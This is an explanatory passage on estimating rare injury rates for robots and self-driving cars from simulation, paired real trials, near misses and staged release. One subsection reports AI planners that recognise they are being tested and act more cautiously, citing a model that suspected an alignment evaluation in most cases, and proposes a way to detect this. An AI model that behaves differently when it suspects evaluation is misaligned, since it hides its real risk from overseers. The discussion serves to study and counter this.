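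The mean-square error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and only the variance falls as the number of rollouts grows. Suppose the simulated rate is 10⁻⁶ and the real rate is twice that. Plain sampling with 100 million rollouts, which costs $95 million, gives a root-mean-square error of 50.2% of the real rate. Running ten times as many, for $950 million, only reduces the error to 50.0%.

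*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) lists the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims as an open question in testing self-driving cars. As a first step, it gives one worked example of how to reason formally from simulated results to real ones.

### How far apart the two probabilities can be

Let S be the distribution of rollouts in the simulator and R the distribution in the world. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event A:

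TV(S, R) = max |S(A) − R(A)|.

"The robot injures someone" is one such event, so

|p_sim − p_real| ≤ TV(S, R).

If the distance is 0.01 and the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁶, the real probability could be just over 1%, which is 10,000 times the target. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 robots would injure about 2,000 people a day.

Tightening this bound requires knowing where the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1% of tasks involve an oven door that the simulator models badly, so the real arm always moves differently in those tasks. The distance is then about 0.01, whether or not the different movement is dangerous. The real failure rate is about 1% if that movement always burns someone, but it may still be 10⁻⁶ if the arm only takes a longer path around the door.

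Showing that the distance is small enough takes a lot of real data. If real rollouts lie at a distance δ from simulated ones, the distribution of results from n independent real trials is at most nδ from the distribution expected if the simulator were perfect. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 trials, that is 0.01, so no statistical test could reliably detect the difference. A developer would need on the order of a million real tasks, which is not a large reduction from the 3 million needed for the clean-run test.

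Small errors also add up during a task. If the simulator's distribution for each half-second step is within ε of the real one, the distance between the simulated and real distributions over T steps can reach about Tε. For a kitchen task of 360 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵, it can reach 0.36%.

Total variation also counts harmless differences. If the simulator places the arm exactly one millimetre too far left in every rollout, no simulated path ever coincides with a real one. The distance is then 1 and the bound is useless, although the simulator may be excellent. A more forgiving approach compares safety scores in paired trials, meaning scenarios that the tester runs both on the real robot and in the simulator. Suppose the two scores differ by at most Δ, except in a share δ of scenarios. A real failure then requires either a simulated score within Δ of the threshold or one of the exceptions, so

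p_real ≤ P( f_sim ≤ γ + Δ ) + δ.

If the simulated clearance between a hot pan and a person is within 3 cm of the real one in all but one task in 1,000, the developer can require the simulated robot to keep an extra 3 cm of clearance. But failures in the exceptional tasks alone could still make the failure probability as high as 0.1%, a thousand times the target.

For rare events, a limit on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities would be more useful than a limit on their difference. If no kind of rollout is more than C times as common in the world as in the simulator, then p_real ≤ C · p_sim. With C = 5, a simulated rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough to show that the real rate is at most 10⁻⁶. But C is hard to establish because it has to hold for the one-in-a-million rollouts, which hardly anyone has observed. It is also infinite if some real injury cannot happen in the simulator.

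### Why searches end up at the simulator's mistakes

A failure search looks for the scenarios with the lowest simulated scores. A simulated score is the real score plus the simulator's error, so the search tends to pick scenarios where the error is large and negative. If the real score and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the standard deviation of the real score, then the error accounts on average for a fifth of an extreme scenario's shortfall from the mean simulated score. If the standard deviations are equal, the error accounts for half of the shortfall.

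Simulator errors are often worse than this, because they are tiny in most rollouts and very large in a few. For instance, a physics engine may start two objects slightly overlapping and throw them apart at high speed. Suppose that in reality the kitchen robot keeps 50 cm from people on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so contact is a five-sigma event with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If a glitch causes a false collision in one rollout in 100,000, then 97% of the simulated injuries are glitches and the simulated rate is 36 times too high. Splitting would copy the glitches, and importance sampling trained to find injuries would produce more of them.

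Lee and colleagues' aircraft study is a milder case, because its simulator left out pilots' traffic alerts and so probably made sudden dives and climbs look too likely.

An engineer who examines the failures can recognise many such errors and repair the simulator. But the search only finds errors that make the robot look more dangerous than it is. If simulated handles never slip, the accidents that slipping would cause don't appear among the failures, so nobody looks for the error. Repairs prompted by searches therefore mostly lower the estimated failure rate, whatever the real rate is. To find errors that make the robot look safer than it is, a developer has to start from real events, for example by recreating near misses and checking whether they also happen in the simulator.

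### Simulated crashes on a real track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took cases from a failure search to a test track in California. A car running Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The team scanned the track to build a detailed copy in a simulator, then used VerifAI to vary when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team classed a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

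About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team repeated seven of the tests on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform: two unsafe cases, three safe cases close to the unsafe region, and two safe cases well away from it. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
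| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. This is a good result for finding bugs, because a tester who picked track runs at random might have seen no failures all day.

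The study is much weaker evidence about probabilities. Of the 15 runs that should have been safe, 14 were. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true share of unsafe runs would be 0.2% to 32%. That share matters a lot because nearly all scenarios are safe in simulation. If 1% of these scenarios were unsafe on the track, they would contribute almost as much to the real failure rate as the simulated failures do (0.98% against 1.25%). As simulated failures become rarer, the real rate depends more on scenarios that were safe in simulation.

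To find the source of the differences, Fremont and colleagues then measured the pedestrian's actual timing in four track runs and simulated each run five more times with the measured values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 units, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

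The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled the effect of a slight uphill slope inaccurately. Other possible causes include GPS error, sparser laser data in simulation and the different computer that ran Apollo. The team concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees without real tests. For example, under the extra-clearance bound, if the car's position could be off by 5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay 7.5 metres from the pedestrian, and it did so in none of the seven cases.

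### Measuring the gap for a controller

For simple robots, engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality directly and build it into the simulator. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* for small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory, and for a four-legged robot. They modelled each robot as a unicycle, a point that has a position and a heading and can drive forward or turn.

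The method has three steps:

1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command and record how far its next position and heading are from the model's prediction. Repeat this N times and keep the largest discrepancy, Λ.
2. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the simulation.
3. Adjust the controller until it passes randomised tests in this harsher simulator, then run it on the real robot.

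The guarantee follows the same logic as the clean-run test. If more than a share ε of discrepancies were larger than Λ, the chance that none of N independent measurements would exceed Λ would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 600 measurements on the wheeled robots, the team could say with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of discrepancies are no larger than Λ. With 100 measurements on the legged robot, they could say the same of at least 97%, also with 95% confidence.

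Without further tuning, the controllers then avoided obstacles and reached their goals in all 40 real runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the legged one. Those runs alone support upper bounds on the failure probability no tighter than 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the legged one.

The 99.5% guarantee applies to a single time step, and a test run could last 200 steps. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of a discrepancy larger than Λ, 63% of runs would contain at least one. The guarantee doesn't cover those runs, though many of the discrepancies would be harmless. It also applies only to the random positions and commands used in the measurements, and a controller may steer the robot into situations that were rare in the measurements.

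To cover every step of a kitchen task with a total exception rate of 10⁻⁶, a developer would need about 1.1 billion measurements. That is the number of half-second steps in 3 million tasks, so measuring the gap would take as much robot time as the clean-run test. One advantage is that nobody has to stand near the robot during the measurements. However, a kitchen simulator has to predict camera images and people, whereas the unicycle's state is just three numbers.

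The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the environment. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that a related method could be used to distinguish environments by their gaps. A gap measured on a laboratory floor may therefore underestimate the gap on a wet kitchen floor.

### Predicting success from edited photographs

Robots that act on camera images need a simulator that produces convincing images, and building one for a new room can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids simulating the robot's movement. It takes real photographs from the start of a task and uses an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, or to add a person standing nearby. A second model discards edits that don't match the instruction.

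The program feeds each edited photograph to the robot's control network and flags it as an anomaly if the network's internal representation of it is too far from those of ordinary photographs. The team sets the cut-off so that the program flags a share of ordinary photographs equal to the robot's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate under a new condition is the share of edited photographs that the program doesn't flag.

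In more than 500 real trials under twelve conditions, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one control network and 19 for another. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one network's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, but a person standing close by made little difference. The program correctly predicted that table height would matter more, which would have been hard to guess. Retraining a network with data from the three conditions where it was predicted to do worst raised its success rate there two- to sevenfold.

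If the team divided the trials evenly, each network had about 20 per condition, so the measured rates could themselves be off by around 10 points. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Still, an error of 10 points is 100,000 times the kitchen robot's target. A photograph from the start of a task also can't show what happens when the arm touches a person's hand.

### Generated video as a simulator

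Video models can simulate the whole task. The robot's control network chooses a movement, the video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the network responds to the generated images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings so that it generates four camera views at once. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on a two-armed robot. The simulated trials ranked the versions accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low. They also tested the best version with a different background, soft toys added as distractions or a different object to pick up. The predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86.

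The team also used the video model to search for dangerous behaviour. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When asked to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both failures with real props, so they were not errors in the video model. The search shows that such failures exist but does not measure how often they happen.

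Each of these rollouts lasted eight seconds, less than a twentieth of a kitchen task. The model also simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared spontaneously. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports stable video for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, so length may soon stop being an obstacle, but stable video can still show contact incorrectly.

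The highest published agreement between simulated and real scores comes from *RoboWorld*, by Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026). They ran eight control networks in a video model, using starting images from RoboArena, a distributed benchmark of real-robot trials. GPT-4o scored 4,186 generated rollouts on a scale from 0 to 5. The networks' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their real scores. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.94 to 0.998, because there were only eight networks.

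That correlation depends on giving partial credit. If an object vanishes from the video just after the robot has picked it up, the robot still gets points for its progress. With plain success rates, the correlation falls to 0.901 and its interval widens to about 0.54 to 0.98. Jeon and colleagues explain that a success-or-failure score doesn't separate the robot's errors from the video model's. An injury estimate needs that kind of score, and partial credit doesn't help, because if the video goes wrong just before contact, the rollout can't show whether the robot would have hurt anyone.

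They also edited the starting images to show places like a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and the correlation was still 0.970. But they compared these results with the same real scores as before, since nobody had run the robots in those places. The result shows that the ranking holds when the scenery changes in the video model, but not that the model can predict how a robot would do in a mine.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a video model a good evaluator. The study used 324,000 short video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition, chained into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. People scored each episode by whether it ended as the real trial had and how realistic it looked. Some common measures of video quality were misleading. Background steadiness, for example, had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, partly because a completely frozen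 video has a perfectly steady background.

On tasks such as putting a banana in a basket, several competition models overestimated how often the robot would succeed, because their videos looked plausible even when the robot acted badly. The error in the Veo study was the opposite, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every video model. GigaWorld-1, the team's own model, came closer to the real rates. Ma and colleagues did not fix the tendency to be too optimistic about failures that depend on contact, which they leave for future work. This is the worst kind of error for the kitchen robot, because nearly all burns and cuts involve contact.

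### Agreement on averages says little about rare injuries

These correlations are based on how often robots complete ordinary tasks, and a simulator can predict that accurately while being badly wrong about injuries. If it misrepresents one task in 1,000, the success rate shifts by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for any robot study to detect, but the same error could raise the injury rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³.

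The correlation between simulated and real failure rates would be 1 even if every simulated rate were half the real one, because correlation ignores scale. A correct ranking of robots by success may also be the reverse of their ranking by safety, because a robot that moves fast and never hesitates may finish more jobs but hit more people.

The number of real trials also limits how tightly a developer can bound the simulator's error rate. If a simulator had correctly predicted the outcomes of all 1,600 trials in the Veo study, and those trials were independent draws from the operating distribution, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the simulator would be wrong in fewer than 0.19% of tasks. That upper bound is about 1,900 times the injury target.

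A developer can test the simulator closer to the tail by comparing the full distribution of safety scores in simulation and in reality. For example, the developer could check whether hot pans come within 60, 30 and 10 cm of people as often in the simulator as in real kitchens. If a pan comes within 10 cm once in 10,000 tasks, 100,000 real tasks would provide about ten such events, enough to expose a tenfold error. Agreement at all three distances would make the simulated injury rate more believable. That rate would still be an extrapolation, and it could be wrong if something changes in the last few centimetres, such as when a sensor stops detecting the hand.

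### When the model recognises the test

If a planner that uses a language model infers from the rendered images or the stilted requests that it is in a test, it may act more carefully than it would in a home. Older control software could not introduce this error. The error formula groups it with wrong physics or sensors, because the simulator's inputs to the planner cause the difference in behaviour.

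The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding concerns software agents, not robots, and a model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily behave differently.

Suppose the planner recognises the test in a share q of simulated tasks and never causes an injury in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in a home. The simulated injury rate is then (1 − q) times the real one. At q = 0.96 it is 1/25 of the real rate, and running more rollouts would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias. The simulated rate can also be too high if odd-looking images confuse the planner and cause mistakes that it wouldn't make in a real kitchen.

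A developer can check whether the planner is more cautious in simulation than in real use without putting anyone at risk. The developer recreates recorded scenes and requests from real kitchens in the simulator, then gives the planner both versions many times. If the planner refuses risky requests more often in the recreated scenes, the simulated injury rate is probably too low. This comparison works only if the planner treats the recordings as real use. If it treated both versions as tests, it would be equally careful in each, and the results would show no difference.

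## Correcting simulated estimates with real trials

A few hundred real trials can correct the average of many thousands of simulated ones. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine a few accurate measurements with many rough predictions. It works for common outcomes such as dropped objects. But at an injury rate of 10⁻⁶, a few hundred trials will almost certainly contain no injuries, so a developer also needs other kinds of evidence.

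### The simulator's average plus a correction

The tester draws scenarios at random from the operating distribution, uses n of them for paired trials and runs another N only in the simulator. If Y is a real outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and f is the simulated outcome of the same scenario, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first sum covers the simulation-only scenarios and the second covers the pairs. The second term, called the rectifier, measures the simulator's bias and removes it. The estimate therefore equals the real failure probability on average, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

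Suppose the kitchen robot drops something in 4% of 10,000 simulated tasks. In 200 paired trials, it drops something 14 times in reality (7%) and 9 times in the simulator (4.5%). The correction is the difference, 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6.5%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Running more simulations shrinks the first term almost to zero but doesn't change the second. The simulator therefore helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), the variance of the real outcomes. If eight of the 200 scenarios led to a drop both in simulation and in reality, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 370 real trials to get the same precision.

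Paired trials correct for wrong physics, wrong sensor models and a faulty failure test, as long as someone judges the real outcomes correctly. They correct for a wrong operating distribution only if the scenarios come from real homes. If laboratory staff invent the scenarios, the result estimates the failure probability in those scenarios rather than in real homes.

### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a robot arm, calling their version SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to turn a photograph of each into a 3D model. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 objects from an existing library.

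The team tested two control networks. They trained the first on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested it on the same task with other objects. The second was π0, a VLA trained further on seven objects, and its task was to put objects into a box. The team scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task, with partial credit in between. The last column of the table shows how many fewer real trials SureSim needed than an estimate from real trials alone, for a 90% confidence interval of the same width.

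| Test | Paired trials | Extra simulations | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato network, new objects | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

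For the tomato network, each paired trial used one object, which the real robot attempted from five positions, so 60 pairs took 300 real attempts. Judging by the variances, the savings in the first two rows could have been 48% and 35%. The actual savings were smaller partly because the team used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, and these are wider than the usual approximations.

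The third row is the most relevant to safety. π0 averaged 0.983 in real trials from the three easier positions, and the simulator could not predict which attempts would go wrong, so subtracting its predictions doubled the variance. A robot that is nearly ready for sale also succeeds almost every time, so its developer may face the same problem.

To get even moderate correlations, the team used the same random seeds in simulation and in the real trials. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square, because a tiny shift in position could change the outcome.

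The extra objects are a weakness of the study because the method assumes that they come from the same distribution as the real ones. In simulation, however, π0 scored 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. That difference lowers the estimate to almost five points below the average real score of 0.825. Badithela and colleagues explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

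Other researchers are extending the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies it to fine manipulation, using 3D reconstructions of real scenes. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence intervals that stay valid even if the tester checks them after every real trial and stops early.

### Choosing how far to trust the simulator

SureSim subtracts the whole simulated score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, subtract a multiple of it, a technique known as control variates:

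μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βGⱼ.

Here F is the real measurement, G is the simulated one, n is the number of pairs and k is the number of extra simulations. With β = 1, this is prediction-powered inference. The best β depends on how strongly the two measurements vary together, and it gives a variance of

(Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)),

where ρ is their correlation. If the simulator predicts nothing, the best β is zero and the estimate reduces to the average of the real trials. A bad simulator then does no harm, although in practice the tester has to estimate β from the same small sample.

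The team, mostly from Nvidia, tested this on recordings of real drives. A simulator rebuilt each recorded scene and ran the same driving software in it. For intersections, the team had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulations, and measured the closest distance to another vehicle. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. Control variates cut the variance by 82.9%, so a tester using only real drives would need 807 of them for the same precision. Across two measurements and two types of road, the reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

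With a correlation that high, unlimited simulations would cut the variance by 99%, so the number of extra simulations was the main limit on the reduction. But the simulator started from a recording of the drive it had to predict. Simulating a kitchen is harder if the simulator has to predict how a person will move.

The method helped much less with a four-legged robot following speed commands. Across 200 pairs, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was only 6% lower than with the 200 real trials alone, because 150 pairs remained for the estimate. Luo and colleagues report a benefit equivalent to 38% more real tests, but this figure doesn't count the 50 pairs used for training.

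Badithela and colleagues object that control variates rely on a variance estimated from few trials, so the confidence interval can be too narrow. In their tests with one simulator standing in for reality, the intervals contained the true average less often as the number of extra simulations grew.

### When no paired trial ends in an injury

Luo and colleagues estimate averages and state that rare, extreme outcomes are not their focus. The reason is clear from the variance. When failures are rare, Var(Y) is about p_real, and

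Var(Y − f) ≈ p_real + p_sim − 2p_both,

where p_both is the chance that a scenario ends in failure both in reality and in the simulator. With β = 1, the simulator helps only if more than half of its failures also happen in reality.

In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe. If a simulator predicted injuries equally well, and its injury rate equalled the real one, using it would reduce the number of real tasks needed to measure an injury rate of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% from 100 million to 75 million. If 99% of its simulated injuries also happened in real trials, 2 million real tasks would be enough.

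Most developers will have far fewer trials. Suppose 300 paired trials contain no injury in simulation or in reality. Every difference is zero, so the correction is zero and leaves the simulator's estimate unchanged. The measured variance of the differences is also zero, so an error bar based on it doesn't account for the simulator's bias. But by the clean-run rule, a failure mode absent from the simulator could still injure someone in up to about 1% of tasks, 10,000 times the target. The intervals that Badithela and colleagues use don't have this fault, because they would extend at least a percentage point above the simulated estimate.

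A developer can run extra pairs of real and simulated trials in scenes the simulator rates as dangerous, then reweight the results. This helps only in part, because the extra trials target failures that appear in simulation. They won't target failures caused by a glass door, for example, if the simulator renders the door as a solid wall.

### Learning from near misses

Real tasks provide information even when nobody gets hurt. If the robot records the smallest gap between a hot pan and a person in every task, extreme value theory can extend the pattern of close approaches to contact. For a small enough distance u, the share of approaches within u that end in contact is roughly

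(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how quickly closer approaches become rarer, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ).

Suppose the pan comes within 10 cm of someone in 100 of 100,000 real tasks, and σ is 1.45 cm. If ξ is zero, one approach in 1,000 ends in contact, so the probability of contact is 10⁻⁶ per task. If ξ is 0.2, the probability rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and if ξ is −0.2, it is zero. With 100 approaches, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can hardly rule out 0.2 or −0.2, and the probability of contact could be zero or 13 times the acceptable limit.

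The method also assumes that contact is an extreme outcome of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when a person and a robot arm share a counter, but it fails for the robot that confuses two people's names, because no near misses precede that accident. Near misses are therefore better evidence about the risk from clumsy movement than about the risk from misunderstood instructions.

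### Counting failure-free operation

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a record of failure-free operation with earlier evidence from design and simulation. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution for p, and a developer could pick one that gives a good answer. The conservative version requires only a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁷", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

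Write θ for the stated confidence, ε for the claimed limit and b for the target. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above b. After n tasks without an injury, the confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

For the kitchen robot, with θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁷ and b = 10⁻⁶, the conservative method needs about 830,000 clean tasks to raise the confidence from 90% to 95%. After 300 clean tasks, the confidence is only 90.002%. The ordinary clean-run test needs 3 million clean tasks to reach 95%. With θ = 0.5, the conservative method needs 3.3 million, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing required.

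A single injury reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% prior probability at p = 0, which the injury rules out. To avoid this, the developer also has to state a lower limit on p. Justifying the 90% is harder. If it is based on the simulator, the simulator's errors carry over into the calculation.

### Releasing robots in stages

A developer can also limit exposure while the evidence accumulates by running trials in stages, each of which doubles the total number of tasks. After n tasks without an injury, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, so if p were at that bound, the next n tasks would cause about three injuries. Going from 300 tasks to 3 million takes 14 stages.

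Fleet size affects how much harm occurs before the developer can react. Suppose a missed failure mode injures someone in 1% of tasks and reports take a day to reach the developer. If each robot does twenty tasks a day, a fleet of ten would injure about two people before the developer stopped it, and a fleet of 10,000 would injure about 2,000.

He and colleagues propose a similar cycle for proving that risk is low, which is to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold, reduce it, and then show that it is below a lower threshold. Software updates complicate this cycle, as they do the clean-run test. Early stages also provide little evidence about attackers, who may not target a robot until many homes have one.

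Staged release is still an experiment on the public. Unlike the other two methods, it can reveal a failure nobody thought to simulate, but only through at least one accident or near miss.

### What Waymo's mileage can measure

Self-driving taxis have now driven enough miles that some harms can be measured directly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the published reductions.

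| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

With 183 crashes, the injury rate has a relative error of about 7%. The serious-crash rate is less precise because it is based on only three crashes, but chance can't explain a reduction this large. The 95% interval for three events is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85%.

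Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Their clean-run test requires 275 million miles without a death, almost exactly that distance, but measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 32 times as many miles.

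To learn about deaths sooner, Waymo went back to simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes humans have, but they can't reveal a new kind of crash that only the software would cause.

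The road results are also limited because they exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow, and combine many software versions. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The serious-injury figures for human drivers are not adjusted for unreported crashes, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but others can check it because Waymo publishes the data and uses crash reports required by US law.

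A kitchen-robot fleet could gather comparable evidence quickly. Together, 10,000 robots doing 200,000 tasks a day would complete the 3 million tasks of a clean-run test in 15 days and the 100 million needed to estimate the injury rate with 10% precision in 500 days. But if the robots met the injury target exactly and one injury in 1,000 were fatal, even bounding the death rate at 10⁻⁹ per task would take 41 years.

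### What regulators ask of simulation

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also submit to audits of their safety management, record safety data and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

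*ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed rules, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required parts of validation, so simulation alone is not enough. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. That would help a regulator spot an estimate that depends on physics the simulator models poorly.

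Regulators have mostly avoided specifying how many paired trials make a simulator credible. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes their drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This flexibility suits a field whose methods are still changing, but it leaves assessors to decide how many trials are enough.

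UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mainly road vehicles, takes the same approach. It requires a safety case, and a developer who relies on simulation must give evidence that the simulator is valid for the claim it supports. The standard sets no maximum failure rate.

The UN rules cover only road vehicles, and general-purpose robots may have no equivalent. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, focuses on identifying and reducing hazards. A kitchen-robot developer could voluntarily adopt the automotive requirements by publishing the simulator's known limits, the results of paired trials and the injuries recorded after release.
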